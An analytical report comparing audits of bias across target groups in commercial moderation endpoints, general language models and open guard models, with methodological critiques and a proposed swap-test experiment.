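OpenAI flagged 72 of 446 acceptable texts about men, or 16 percent, compared with about 3 percent of all acceptable texts. Relative to their overall rates, all five systems flagged acceptable texts about women less often than those about men, the opposite of what Rozado had found for insults. But these texts were film summaries, not copies of the same text with the group swapped, so they differ in much more than the group. The researchers had found films about men partly through lists of films about kings, princes and brothers, and films about women through a list of films in which two named women talk about something other than a man. Of the 50 OpenAI false alarms they read, 29 involved violence, so the high rate for men may only reflect more fighting in films about kings.

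The most consistent result was that religions other than Christianity had ratios above 1 on every system, for both short and long texts. OpenAI flagged 44 percent of the acceptable shorter texts about these religions, compared with roughly 25 percent of those about Christianity. LGBT people had the largest gaps in the swap test, but OpenAI's ratio for them in the longer texts was no higher than for straight people.

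The researchers also ran the Identity Phrase Templates through all five systems. This was the closest they came to a swap test, and the results qualify the finding that OpenAI was the least affected service. OpenAI's median score for harmless sentences about LGBT people was 2.26 times its median for all harmless templates, but for sentences about straight people it was 2.55 times. Swapping "gay" for "straight" could therefore produce a small gap even though OpenAI over-scored both words. The problem was minor in absolute terms, since OpenAI flagged only 79 of about 7,400 harmless sentences about LGBT people. OpenAI had also trained its classifier on similar artificial sentences, so it may perform better on templates than on real posts.

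The two language models showed opposite racial gaps on the same harmless template sentences. Claude flagged about a third of the sentences about white people and about 5 percent of those about non-white people. Llama Guard also flagged about a third of the sentences about white people, but half of those about non-white people.

### Missing groups and retired versions

Hartmann and colleagues covered eight marginalised groups and tested only English. They included no political groups, so their audit can't confirm or contradict Rozado's results for Democrats and Republicans. The swap test used men, white people, straight people and Christians only as a baseline. The researchers also didn't test combined identities, such as black women.

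It is hard to tell exactly which versions of the services the audit tested. The overview table in the main text lists Google's PaLM 2 model under OpenAI and OpenAI's text-moderation-001 under Google. A fuller table in the appendix assigns both to the right companies, so the main text seems to have swapped them. Even the corrected entry for OpenAI is doubtful, because OpenAI had probably released text-moderation-007 before the audit began. The Amazon version is dated November 2017, but Amazon's cloud division, AWS, introduced toxicity detection only on 9 November 2023, according to its *Amazon Comprehend launches new trust and safety features* (2023). The 2017 date must therefore refer to the interface, not the classifier.

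The audit tested Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, which Microsoft deprecated in February 2024, a month before the audit started, and will retire on 15 March 2027. Its text categories covered sexual, offensive and profane language but had no separate category for hate, which may partly explain its weak results. Microsoft recommends Azure AI Content Safety as the replacement. According to Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions*, the newer service has a hate category with several levels of severity and supports languages other than English. These changes could widen or narrow the gaps between groups, so the audit's figures should not be applied to the new service.

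Amazon still offers toxicity detection, the service that the audit tested. AWS's *Amazon Comprehend feature availability change* lists three features that Amazon closed to new customers on 30 April 2026. The list includes a classifier for unsafe prompts that Amazon launched together with toxicity detection, but not toxicity detection itself. Amazon did not disclose a model version in 2024, so customers cannot easily tell whether the gaps for Muslim and Jewish terms apply to the classifier they use now.

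At the time of the audit, Google warned customers in its documentation that "you should not depend on the scores for reliability or accuracy". Hartmann and colleagues urged Google to recalibrate its classifier, and asked all the providers to publish more about their systems' weaknesses and how to choose a threshold. In an interview for the Weizenbaum Institute's *Lost in Content Moderation* (2025), Hartmann said the companies should also involve marginalised communities and non-governmental organisations in this work. He mentioned no response from Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

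## Seven systems and 125 groups

The audit of five APIs left out political groups and used men, white people and Christians only as a baseline. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) put 125 groups, including all of these, into the same 7,668 hateful sentences and scored the results with seven systems. It appears to be the widest such test of moderation systems. OpenAI's endpoint gave the sentences an average score of 0.81 when they targeted Christians and 0.42 when they targeted "woke people". For the same two groups, Mistral's endpoint gave averages of 0.97 and 0.94.

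Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes, both at the University of Pennsylvania, did not publish averages for women and men or for Democrats and Republicans, so their study does not show whether the order Rozado found on an older OpenAI model in 2023 still holds.

### How the sentences fit together

Each hateful sentence has up to four parts:

1. A quantifier, "All" or "Some".
2. One of the 125 groups.
3. A hateful phrase, such as "are criminals", "are diseased" or "are too sensitive".
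4. An optional addition: one of 25 weak incitements ("and we can't let them continue unchecked"), 25 strong ones ("and they need to be exterminated") or 20 calls to action ("Let's burn their building down"). With the option of adding nothing, that makes 71 possibilities.

Fasching and Lelkes used every combination, which researchers call a full factorial design. They state that they had 55 hateful phrases, but their totals fit 54:

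2 × 125 × 54 × 71 = 958,500

With 55 phrases, there would be 976,250 sentences, or 7,810 per group instead of 7,668. Another 318,750 positive sentences and 60,000 neutral ones served as controls.

Only one of the 71 possibilities adds nothing, so just 108 of each group's sentences, or 1.4 percent, are plain insults of the kind Rozado used. Almost two thirds of the sentences contain a strong incitement or a call to action. The averages therefore mostly describe how the systems score incitement, where saturation leaves little room for groups to differ. Fasching and Lelkes did not report the plain insults separately, and the gaps between groups could be considerably larger for those.

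### Three kinds of score

The seven systems produce different kinds of output. The moderation endpoints of OpenAI and Mistral return a confidence between 0 and 1 and a verdict. Perspective returns a toxicity score, which Fasching and Lelkes treated as a hate score, and no verdict. The other four systems are general language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, GPT-4o from OpenAI, Mistral Large, and DeepSeek V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The researchers prompted each one to rate a text for hate speech from 1 (none) through 5 (moderate) to 10 (extreme), and to add T if it needed flagging or F if it was safe. They left hate speech undefined to see what each model would count as hateful.

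They do not explain how they converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, but the results suggest the formula. The spreads they report for these models are 0.111, 0.333 and 0.444, all multiples of one ninth, as they would be if

score = (rating − 1) / 9

A rating of 5, "moderate hate speech", then becomes 0.44. This score measures severity, while a 0.44 from OpenAI's endpoint indicates uncertainty about whether the text is hateful at all.

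| System | Kind of score | Average over all hateful sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's endpoint | confidence | 0.943 |
| Mistral Large | severity rating | 0.797 |
| DeepSeek V3 | severity rating | between 0.583 and 0.714 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | severity rating | between 0.583 and 0.714 |
| OpenAI's endpoint | confidence | between 0.583 and 0.714 |
| GPT-4o | severity rating | 0.569 |
| Perspective | toxicity | 0.514 |

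The two endpoints both return a confidence score, so they are easier to compare. The middle half of the scores spanned 0.014 for Mistral's endpoint and 0.747 for OpenAI's. Fasching and Lelkes interpret the wider spread as less consistent decision-making. But a classifier that separated their test sentences well would also have a wide spread, because the sentences range from complaints about sensitivity to calls for extermination, and their targets range from blind people to Nazis.

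### Slurs in the category averages

Fasching and Lelkes sorted the groups into twelve categories and averaged the scores of all seven systems.

| Category | Terms | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual orientation | 8 | 0.822 | 0.194 |
| Race | 20 | 0.786 | 0.231 |
| Gender | 9 | 0.769 | 0.223 |
| Religion | 13 | 0.737 | 0.246 |
| Disabilities | 13 | 0.719 | 0.252 |
| Occupation | 3 | 0.696 | 0.251 |
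| Migration | 6 | 0.686 | 0.270 |
| Age | 5 | 0.599 | 0.288 |
| Class | 10 | 0.576 | 0.296 |
| Education | 9 | 0.557 | 0.311 |
| Ideology | 17 | 0.557 | 0.280 |
| Interest groups | 12 | 0.500 | 0.311 |

The traits that hate speech policies usually protect are at the top, a pattern similar to Rozado's ranking. The order within the upper half is less reliable because the categories contain different shares of slurs. The paper does not assign each term to a category, but the counts allow a good guess. The full list has three neutral terms for sexual orientation ("gay people", "LGBTQ+ people" and "straight people") and five sexual slurs, making up the eight in the table. The nine gender terms are evidently men, women, transgender people and six slurs. Only one of the 13 religion terms is a slur.

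A slur raises the score whoever it refers to. If the five sexual slurs averaged 0.92, for example, the three neutral terms would have averaged 0.66, below the figure for religion. So the table does not show that the systems respond more strongly to attacks on "gay people" than to attacks on "Muslims".

But slurs cannot explain the whole pattern, because religion has almost no slurs and still averages 0.18 more than education. As a group, the systems seem to treat a religion as a more serious target than a level of schooling, even when the rest of the sentence is identical.

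The hateful phrases also suit some groups better than others. Of the 20 that Fasching and Lelkes print as a sample, at least five are typical of attacks on immigrants, including "are taking jobs from us" and "need to go back to where they came from". These make sense about refugees but very little about homeschooled students. A classifier could reasonably be less confident that they are hateful when they target homeschooled students, which would lower the average for education. The design also counts "All Nazis are evil" as hate speech, though many people would consider it fair comment, and this probably lowers the average for ideology.

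### "Christians" and "woke people"

The paper's text gives averages for two groups, Christians and "woke people", on nearly every system. "Woke people" is a label, usually a critical one, for people with progressive views on race, gender and similar issues.

| System | Christians | "Woke people" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's endpoint | 0.814 | 0.417 | 0.397 |
| GPT-4o | 0.588 | 0.464 | 0.124 |
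| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.642 | 0.538 | 0.104 |
| Perspective | 0.588 | 0.508 | 0.080 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.711 | 0.646 | 0.065 |
| Mistral's endpoint | 0.970 | 0.943 | 0.027 |
| Mistral Large | not printed | 0.739 | – |

Each column shows how much the systems disagree about one group. The averages for "woke people" run from 0.417 to 0.943, a range of 0.526 that Fasching and Lelkes emphasise. Each row shows whether one system treats the two groups differently, which is what a swap test is meant to find. Mistral's endpoint is at the extreme of both columns, but it treats the two groups almost alike. OpenAI's endpoint has by far the largest gap between the two groups, although its score for Christians is not unusual.

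Press coverage tends to merge the two. The Annenberg School for Communication, where both researchers work, quotes Lelkes as saying that the inconsistencies leave some communities "far more vulnerable to online hate than others". Disagreement between systems would have that effect only if websites ignored each system's scale when setting their thresholds. Perspective's low average scores do not leave a group exposed if Perspective's customers also use a low threshold.

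Fasching and Lelkes suggest combining several models to reduce variation between groups, but a combined score cancels a difference between groups only when the systems disagree about its direction. Averaging the six complete rows would reduce the disagreement between systems, but Christians would still score 0.13 higher than "woke people", because every system scores Christians higher.

The researchers also report that the standard deviation of the scores across the seven systems was above 0.2 for 98 of the 125 groups. This probably overstates the disagreement. The seven averages for "woke people", one of their most dramatic examples, have a standard deviation of only about 0.18. Either "woke people" is one of the 27 groups at or below 0.2 or, more likely, the published figures include the variation between mild and harsh sentences.

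OpenAI's large gap may follow from its definition of hate, which covers religion but not politics. Fasching and Lelkes did not evaluate the separate harassment category, which might flag many of the sentences about "woke people" for customers who use the endpoint's overall flag.

Mistral's result is harder to reconcile with its own definition of hate. For the version launched in 2024, Mistral defined hate as prejudice or hostility "based on protected characteristics". Its current definition gives examples such as race, religion and disability, and does not mention political opinion. Yet the endpoint scored attacks on "woke people" at 0.943. Mistral's near-equal treatment of groups looks fair in the table, but by its own definition it may be over-flagging.

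Part of the contrast between the two endpoints also comes from saturation. As a rough correction, converting the averages to logits changes Mistral's gap from 0.027 to about 0.7 logits and OpenAI's from 0.397 to about 1.8. OpenAI's gap is then less than three times Mistral's, instead of almost fifteen times.

### The missing pairs

The 125 groups include women and men, blacks and whites, Democrats and Republicans, liberals and conservatives, and rich and poor people. Comparing these pairs would avoid most of the problems with the category averages, since the terms are neutral and an insult such as "are evil" fits both sides equally well. The text gives no average for hateful sentences about any of these groups. The researchers show further results only in charts, one with the average scores of selected groups and another with the spread of scores for all 125.

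The text gives averages for other ethnic groups, but no equivalents for white people. Sentences about Asians averaged 0.999 on Mistral's endpoint and 0.627 on Perspective. Averages for sentences with the most severe slur for black people ranged from 0.810 on Perspective to 1.0 on Mistral's endpoint and Claude. An equivalent of the second result would need a comparably severe slur for white people, which may not exist.

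Fasching and Lelkes kept the sentences private to avoid spreading hateful content, so researchers cannot download them to calculate the missing gaps. Researchers could build a similar test from the full list of groups and the 20 sample phrases. OpenAI still offers the model that Fasching and Lelkes tested.

### Working out the hidden thresholds

OpenAI and Mistral do not publish the thresholds behind their flags, so Fasching and Lelkes estimated them. For each system and group, they fitted a curve to the relation between the score s and the chance of a flag:

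P(flag) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bs))

The estimated threshold is −a/b, the score at which this chance is 50 percent. If a system uses one fixed threshold, the curve becomes a vertical step at the same score for every group.

OpenAI's endpoint appeared to flag a sentence when its score exceeded 0.40, and Mistral's when it exceeded 0.629, whatever group the sentence targeted. Mistral's developer guide, *Moderation & Guardrailing*, supports this reading. It describes a threshold chosen for the best performance on an internal test set and does not mention target groups. Any unequal treatment by these endpoints must therefore come from the scores.

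The thresholds also make it possible to estimate how many sentences the endpoints flagged, which the paper does not report by group. Let m be a group's average score, c the threshold and p the share of its sentences above the threshold. A flagged sentence can score at most 1 and an unflagged one at most c, so m cannot exceed p + c(1 − p). It follows that

p ≥ (m − c) / (1 − c)

For Christians on OpenAI's endpoint this gives (0.814 − 0.40) / 0.60, so the endpoint flagged at least 69 percent of the sentences. For "woke people" the flag rate could be anywhere from 3 to 100 percent, so the score gap of 0.397 could reflect a large gap in flag rates or none. Mistral's endpoint flagged at least 92 percent of the sentences about Christians and 85 percent of those about "woke people", so its flag-rate gap was at most 15 points. These limits assume that the averages come from the same category as the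 threshold.

Mistral lets customers replace its threshold with their own. A customer who raised it to 0.95 to reduce false alarms would put the threshold between the two groups' average scores, which could create a gap in flags that doesn't appear at the standard setting.

The general language models had no common threshold. Mistral Large's was around 0.4 for Christians and "woke people", 0.5 for Asians and above 0.6 for slurs against black people. Claude and GPT-4o had the lowest thresholds, which were effectively zero for two severe slurs. Fasching and Lelkes see such differences as a possible sign of systematic bias.

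The evidence for this is weaker than the curves suggest. These models choose from only ten ratings, which become scores 0.11 apart, so the difference between Christians and Asians on Mistral Large is about one rating. The thresholds near zero are not good evidence of leniency or strictness. Claude's average for the worst anti-black slur was 1.0, so it gave essentially every sentence the top rating. With no lower ratings to compare, the curve cannot show where Claude would have stopped flagging.

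A higher threshold for one group may not reduce its protection. If Mistral Large rates attacks on Asians one step higher than attacks on Christians, and its threshold for flagging attacks on Asians is also one step higher, attacks on both groups get the same verdicts. Checking this would require each model's share of T answers for each group.

### Praise for blind people and for the Ku Klux Klan

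Unlike Rozado's test, this study includes positive sentences for comparison, such as "All [group] are great people". Most systems, including OpenAI's endpoint, gave those without slurs average scores below 0.02. OpenAI's result is a clear improvement on an earlier OpenAI classifier, which scored the bare words "black women." as hateful. It also suggests that the endpoint's high scores for attacks on Christians depend on the attack and not on the word "Christians" alone, although scores so close to zero could hide small differences between groups.

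Mistral's endpoint and Perspective averaged about 0.1 on the same sentences. Mistral's average exceeded 0.1 even for praise of blind people, white-collar workers and Republicans, and Perspective's results for these groups were similar. The paper gives no such figure for Democrats. An average of 0.1 is far below Mistral's threshold of 0.629, but a few very high scores could produce that average, and the endpoint would have flagged those sentences.

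The largest difference concerned hate groups. Mistral's endpoint gave scores above 0.99 to praise of white nationalists and of members of the Ku Klux Klan, an American white supremacist organisation. OpenAI's gave the same praise scores of 0.02 and 0.03. Fasching and Lelkes conclude that Mistral and Google seem to rely mainly on the group's identity, while OpenAI gives more weight to the sentence's wording and tone.

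This is convincing for Mistral, but it does not prove an error, since a website may well want to remove "All white nationalists are great people". The evidence for Perspective is weaker. Its highest score was 0.596, for praise of "stupid people", a group name that is itself an insult, and its score for white nationalists was only 0.263.

The systems split differently on praise that contained slurs. For sentences with slurs for black people, Claude's average scores ranged from 0.855 to 0.998, and those of OpenAI's endpoint ranged from 0.018 to 0.142. At a threshold of 0.40, OpenAI's endpoint flagged at most 36 percent of the sentences with the slur that averaged 0.142, though many moderators would remove them all. Across all seven systems, praise averaged 0.616 with the most severe slur for black people, 0.526 with an antisemitic slur and under 0.035 with "commies".

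### Endpoints and general models as moderators

These results do not divide neatly between dedicated endpoints and general models. On praise of extremists, OpenAI's endpoint was much closer to GPT-4o than to Mistral's endpoint. On praise with slurs, Claude was closer to Mistral's endpoint. Both endpoints are adapted language models. Mistral (2024) introduced its endpoint as a language model trained to sort text into nine categories, and OpenAI built its endpoint on GPT-4o.

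Comparing the two OpenAI systems suggests that adapting a model for moderation matters a good deal. GPT-4o scored attacks on Christians 0.124 higher than attacks on "woke people", while the endpoint built on it scored them 0.397 higher. The systems' different scales account for an unknown part of this increase, but OpenAI's additional training and its hate policy probably contribute too.

The endpoints have a practical advantage because they always return a number, while Mistral Large often refused to rate sentences containing pejorative terms. Fasching and Lelkes advise caution with its results but do not report how often it refused for each group. If it mostly refused the worst sentences, its averages for slurs are too low. A website using the model would also have to decide what to do with comments it refused to rate.

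General models, by contrast, have the advantage that a customer can tell them what to look for. This raises the question of whether slightly rewording the instructions would also change which groups a model protects. Fasching and Lelkes tried ten prompts on 1,000 sentences, ten times each, and every model gave very similar answers. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, was above 0.9 for every model.

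Their prompts varied in length, format and definition, but a stronger instruction can have a larger effect. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) assigned political personas to several open models. With Llama-3.1-8B, left-leaning personas marked more texts as hate speech, whichever political side the texts attacked. With two larger models, left- and right-leaning personas were each more sensitive to hate against their own side. The result of a swap test on a general model therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model.

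### No human ratings

Fasching and Lelkes classed all 958,500 sentences as hate speech because of how they were constructed, without having people judge them. They can therefore show that Mistral's endpoint scored sentences about "woke people" far higher than OpenAI's did, but not which score was closer to how people would judge those sentences.

Human ratings sorted by target group exist. *Rating the Raters* (2026) uses 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people rated on ten questions, from how respectful a comment was to whether it called for genocide. The data also record which groups each comment targeted. For the general models, *Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations* (Davidson, 2025) compared model judgments of simulated posts with those of 1,854 people. The posts varied in details such as slurs and the poster's identity.

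Template sentences leave out the writer's identity, which can affect whether a slur counts as hate. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) examined slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed. It found that, for most of these slurs, people were less likely to label a text as hate speech if they assumed the writer belonged to the group. The gap between their labels and Perspective's "identity attack" scores also varied by slur. Praise containing a slur, which Fasching and Lelkes treat as implicit hate, could therefore be harmless or offensive depending on who wrote it.

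Even with human ratings, researchers would have to choose which standard to use. Barnoy (2026) compared ordinary users, AI systems and professional moderators in *Hybrid Moderation in Practice* and found that they applied different thresholds, especially for hate speech.

Fasching and Lelkes plan to compare their results with human perceptions of hate speech. They also plan to analyze sentences with and without incitement separately, which would show how the systems treat plain insults. According to CSSLab, a social science research group at the University of Pennsylvania, Fasching intends to repeat the test on posts from X and podcast transcripts. None of this work appears to have been published yet.

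It is also unclear how much the differences affect users of the large social networks. Fasching told the Annenberg School that Facebook, Instagram and X do not disclose which models they use, though he thought it "highly likely" that they were using or considering these or similar ones. The Independent's *AI models are struggling to identify hate speech, study finds* went further and stated that social media platforms employ the systems. The newspaper contacted the providers for comment but printed no replies.

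Mistral does not appear to have responded to the study elsewhere. It released a new version of its endpoint in March 2026 and deprecated the old one at the end of that month, so the figures of 0.970 and 0.943 are for the deprecated version. Mistral reports in its guide that precision on its internal tests is between 0.8 and 1.0 depending on the category, but gives no breakdown by target group. In August it released Shieldstral, a downloadable classifier for which customers write their own policy as a yes-or-no question. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) argues that no single set of categories is correct for every product. Customers of the new classifier can decide whether attacks on "woke people" should count. Mistral's hate definition did not cover that choice, but it was apparently built into the endpoint.

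## Open guard models

A guard model is a language model with downloadable weights, trained to judge whether a text breaks a safety policy. Well-known examples are Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma, IBM's Granite Guardian, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard. Developers built most of them to screen chatbot conversations, but websites can also run them on comments. When Perspective closes, some of its customers will probably switch to guard models.

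Open guard models are easier to audit than closed services in several ways. An auditor can keep a copy of the version tested, so the model can't change during the audit and other researchers can repeat the test years later. With most guard models, an auditor can also edit the list of protected groups and see how the scores change. But nobody appears to have published a swap test that compares a guard model's scores for identical insults to women and men, or to Democrats and Republicans.

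### From a written policy to a score

A guard model usually receives a written policy along with the text, whereas a customer of a closed endpoint sends only the text. The Llama Guard prompt printed in *DynaGuard* (2025) starts with the task and a numbered list of unsafe categories. Fourteen are standard, including "Hate", "Defamation" and "Elections", and the fifteenth, "Policy Violations", is for the user's own rules. The conversation comes next, followed by an instruction to write "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and any violated categories on the second.

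Before a language model writes a word, it gives every possible next word a probability. The score comes from the probabilities of the two allowed verdicts:

score = P(unsafe) / ( P(unsafe) + P(safe) )

In this invented example, the remaining probability goes to other words:

| Sentence | P(unsafe) | P(safe) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women are selfish | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Men are selfish | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

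The model would output "safe" for both sentences, but a customer with a threshold of 0.40 would flag only the one about women. The auditor can also convert each score to logits by taking the logarithm of P(unsafe)/P(safe), which gives a gap of 0.47 logits here. Unlike some closed services, an open model provides enough decimals for this conversion.

ShieldGemma answers "Yes" or "No" to the question of whether a text violates a principle. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ShieldGemma*, add two adjustable settings to the formula:

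score = ( e^(L_yes/T) + α ) / ( e^(L_yes/T) + e^(L_no/T) + 2α )

L is the logarithm of each answer's probability. With T = 1 and α = 0, the values used in their own evaluation, this is the same ratio as before. Raising either setting moves scores closer to 0.50. In the invented example, T = 2 would shrink the score gap from 0.11 to 0.06 without any change to the model, so an audit needs to report both settings.

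Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on the context, so an auditor must decide whether to count that label as a flag. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes gpt-oss-safeguard as trained to reason from a supplied policy. Its verdict on a sentence may change if its reasoning differs between runs, so it would be safer to run each sentence several times and count the verdicts.

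### Party, class and age in the policies

ShieldGemma's hate speech instruction lists the same eight traits as OpenAI's current definition, in the same order. It omits age, political affiliation and social class (other than caste), so a low hate score for "Republicans are selfish" would again fit the policy.

The fuller policy in the same paper adds age, veteran status and "any other protected status". If annotators followed this version when labelling the training data, the model learned from labels that treat attacks on old people as hate, even though its instruction never mentions age. An auditor could add "age" to the instruction and check whether the model's classifications change.

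| Model | Wording on hate | Party, class and age |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | eight listed traits | none listed in the instruction except caste; age in the fuller policy |
| Llama Guard 3 | "Hate", with no list in the short prompt | left open |
| Qwen3Guard | hate speech, discrimination and insults, with no list | covered as targets of insults |
| WildGuard | a training category for toxic language and hate speech, with no definition | left open |
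| gpt-oss-safeguard | the customer's own policy | the customer decides |

Llama Guard 3 follows a public standard. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) quotes its definition of hate as content that demeans people for their "sensitive, personal characteristics", including race, ethnicity and national origin. Age could fit that phrase more easily than party membership could. Granite Guardian has a "social-bias" category, and according to *Granite Guardian* (2024), customers can define additional risks.

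Qwen3Guard's policy is the broadest. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) puts insults, harassment and hate speech together under "Unethical Acts", so as worded, the policy covers insults to rich people and insults to Muslims equally. A separate category, "Politically Sensitive Topics", covers false information about governments, historical events and public figures. In practice, the model may flag political content more broadly. *TWGuard* (2026) examined 21 harmless Taiwanese texts that Qwen3Guard had flagged and found that 18 involved political topics. A swap test with party names would therefore also need neutral sentences, to show whether the model is flagging the insult or the political topic.

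### What developers report about fairness

Google's developers used a form of the swap test to train ShieldGemma. They asked a language model to find terms such as "male" or "Japanese" in the training texts, replace each with a random term from the same category, and correct the grammar. People then removed bad examples. Each new text kept the original's label, so if "women are too emotional to lead" was labeled hateful, the same sentence about men would be too.

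OpenAI's artificial insults contrasted groups with objects, while Google's method swaps one group for another. Google's method should therefore reduce gaps between groups, at least for gender, race, ethnicity, sexual orientation and religion. Zeng and colleagues don't list age, disability or politics among the categories they swapped. They give no scores by group, before or after using the method, and warn that swapping groups may still change the model's classification because of bias in the text Google first used to train the underlying model.

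Google researchers, three of whom also contributed to ShieldGemma, used a suitable measure in *Debiasing Text Safety Classifiers through a Fairness-Aware Ensemble* (Sturman, Joshi and colleagues, 2024). They took sets of texts that differed only in the group mentioned, calculated the variance of the scores within each set, and averaged it over all the sets. They then trained a small model to combine the outputs of three existing classifiers, giving more weight to examples about groups on which an earlier version had done badly.

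This reduced the average variance of hate scores by 66 percent, or the typical spread by about 42 percent. Before the correction, a harmless request for a meme celebrating Jewish culture scored 0.39, and the same request about Catholic culture scored 0.02. Afterwards they scored 0.01 and 0.00. The study shows that a developer can publish results by group without releasing its training data, though it did not test ShieldGemma.

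No developer of the six guard models appears to have published score differences between target groups. *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (2024) compares the performance of a compressed version of Meta's model across languages.

### The closest published tests

*Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities* (2024) has the closest design to a swap test with hateful sentences. It compares predictions by Llama Guard 3, Perspective and two academic classifiers across HateCheck's seven target groups. It uses only Llama Guard's hate category, which excludes unrelated rules on elections or copyright.

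But the sentences compared differ in more than the group they name. The comparison includes 509 HateCheck sentences about women, while only 421 templates exist in identical form for all seven groups. The sentences in a second set, GPT-HateCheck, are machine-written and vary more. Both sets leave out men, white people and Christians.

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, did compare women with men, but in ordinary web text. They ran three guard models on sentences that mentioned a gender or a region of origin: Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge, a model from academic research. These are the shares of sentences that each system flagged:

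| System | Men | Women | Cisgender people | Transgender people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 19.4% | 30.1% | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 31.3% | 43.3% | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 42.1% | 56.5% | 43.6% | 68.3% |
| List of sexual words | 47.3% | 61.4% | 48.5% | 76.8% |

The word list in the last row can't judge a sentence's meaning, but it flagged sentences about women 14 points more often than sentences about men, evidently because the sentences about women contained more sexual vocabulary. The guard models flag sexual content as well as hate, so the same difference in vocabulary may largely explain their gaps of 11 to 14 points between women and men.

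The sample probably adds to the problem, because it contains only sentences that at least one of four training-data filters had already flagged. Llama Guard 3 flagged 95.9 percent of the sentences about Central Americans, compared with 26.2 percent for other regions. But the word list flagged 99.3 percent of the Central American sentences, so nearly all of them contained sexual terms. Stranisci and colleagues interpret the results as the erasure of marginalised groups. The figures show whose mentions the models would remove from this sample, but not whether changing "women" to "men" would have stopped a sentence from being flagged.

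### Llama Guard 3 on twelve datasets

In *Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias* (October 2025), Majumdar, Chen and colleagues built a benchmark of 46,781 texts from twelve datasets to test whether language models can find prejudice in the text used to train other models. They asked each model whether a text was biased and which of nine traits it targeted. The traits include age and socioeconomic status but not political affiliation.

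The researchers concluded that guard models are insufficient for detecting social bias. They tested only one, Llama Guard 3, and its results varied widely by dataset. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of biased texts a model finds with the share of its flags that are correct.

| Dataset | Material | Llama Guard 3 | Llama 3.1 70B, a general model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | hateful and harmless posts | 90.1 | 91.5 |
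| ToxiGen | machine-written prejudice | 84.1 | 82.2 |
| RedditBias | stereotypes on Reddit | 67.0 | 79.9 |
| CrowS-Pairs | written stereotypes | 50.4 | 95.2 |
| BBQ | stereotyped answers to questions | 16.8 | 73.7 |
| BEC-Pro | links between gender and occupation | 0.0 | 91.5 |

Llama Guard 3 did well on material close to what a moderator would call hate. It failed mostly on stereotypes, many of which a website might not want to delete, so the result matters more for cleaning training data than for moderating comment sections.

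The overall F1 scores also favour models that flag many texts. About 70 percent of the texts were biased, so a classifier that labelled every text biased would get an F1 of about 82. Llama Guard 3 got 75 with ten examples in its prompt. A general Llama model of similar size got 87 but wrongly flagged 75 percent of the unbiased texts, compared with 19 percent for Llama Guard 3.

Majumdar and colleagues also compared how often each model failed to identify the targeted trait. Without examples in the prompt, Llama Guard 3's miss rates for its best and worst traits differed by 51 percentage points. Adding ten relevant examples widened that gap to 76 points, but narrowed the general model's gap from 61 to 30. Adding examples can therefore improve a guard model's average while widening the gap between traits. The texts about each trait were different, so this is not a swap test, and the published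 gaps compare traits such as age and religion, not groups such as Christians and Muslims.

### Reclaimed slurs and editable policies

Chance and Chang's November 2026 audit used 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs against black people, gay men, and women, respectively. At least five members of the affected community had judged whether each post used the slur in a reclaimed or derogatory way. The audit compared four moderation systems (ShieldGemma, Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and OpenAI's endpoint) with four general models, and included Perspective as a baseline.

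Systems built for moderation did not consistently do better or worse than general ones. Overall agreement with the human majority ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was weakest for the slur against black people. WildGuard marked every post with a reclaimed slur as harmful, though its developers designed it for requests to chatbots.

Chance and Chang added a statement to ShieldGemma's policy saying that reclaimed language is not a violation. The model's average score then fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones, and its F1 for reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64. They describe the drop in scores as uniform and say it did not help the model distinguish the two uses. However, the drop was about twice as large for reclaimed posts, which would be expected if the model had applied the exception. Saturation could produce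 the same pattern if the derogatory posts started with higher scores.

They conclude that the systems with the most transparent policies were the most open to adjustment. The evidence for this is thin. They count Llama Guard 3 among the systems that prompts cannot steer, but its prompt contains an editable list of categories, and *Llama Guard* (2023) describes adapting the original version to new policies through the prompt. Its policy is also transparent, since it is a public standard. They count OpenAI's endpoint among the steerable systems and analyse written explanations from it, although it returns only scores and verdicts. ShieldGemma is the only clear example of a moderation system whose scores changed with its policy.

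The researchers used different posts for each slur and asked how a member of the group would be using the word, so this audit also doesn't compare identical insults with only the group changed. Better agreement on one slur could mean that its posts were easier.

### Adding a group to the policy

The missing experiment is straightforward. It would use plain insults, several terms for each group and a fixed copy of each guard model, and would change the policy as well as the group:

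1. Write 100 mild insults, such as "[group] are selfish", and 100 harmless sentences, such as "[group] live in my street".
2. Fill the blanks with both sides of six pairs: women and men, black and white people, Muslims and Christians, Democrats and Republicans, poor and rich people, and old and young people.
3. Score every sentence under the original policy, and record the logits and the flag.
4. Add "political affiliation" to the listed traits and score everything again.
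5. As a control, replace that addition with an irrelevant trait, such as "blood type", because any change to a prompt can shift the scores a little.

The share of a gap that the edit closes is

closure = 1 − (gap after the edit / gap before the edit)

These invented averages, in logits, show how to read the result:

| Policy | Insults to Muslims | Insults to Republicans | Gap | Closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
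| Original | 1.2 | −0.8 | 2.0 | – |
| "Political affiliation" added | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 70% |
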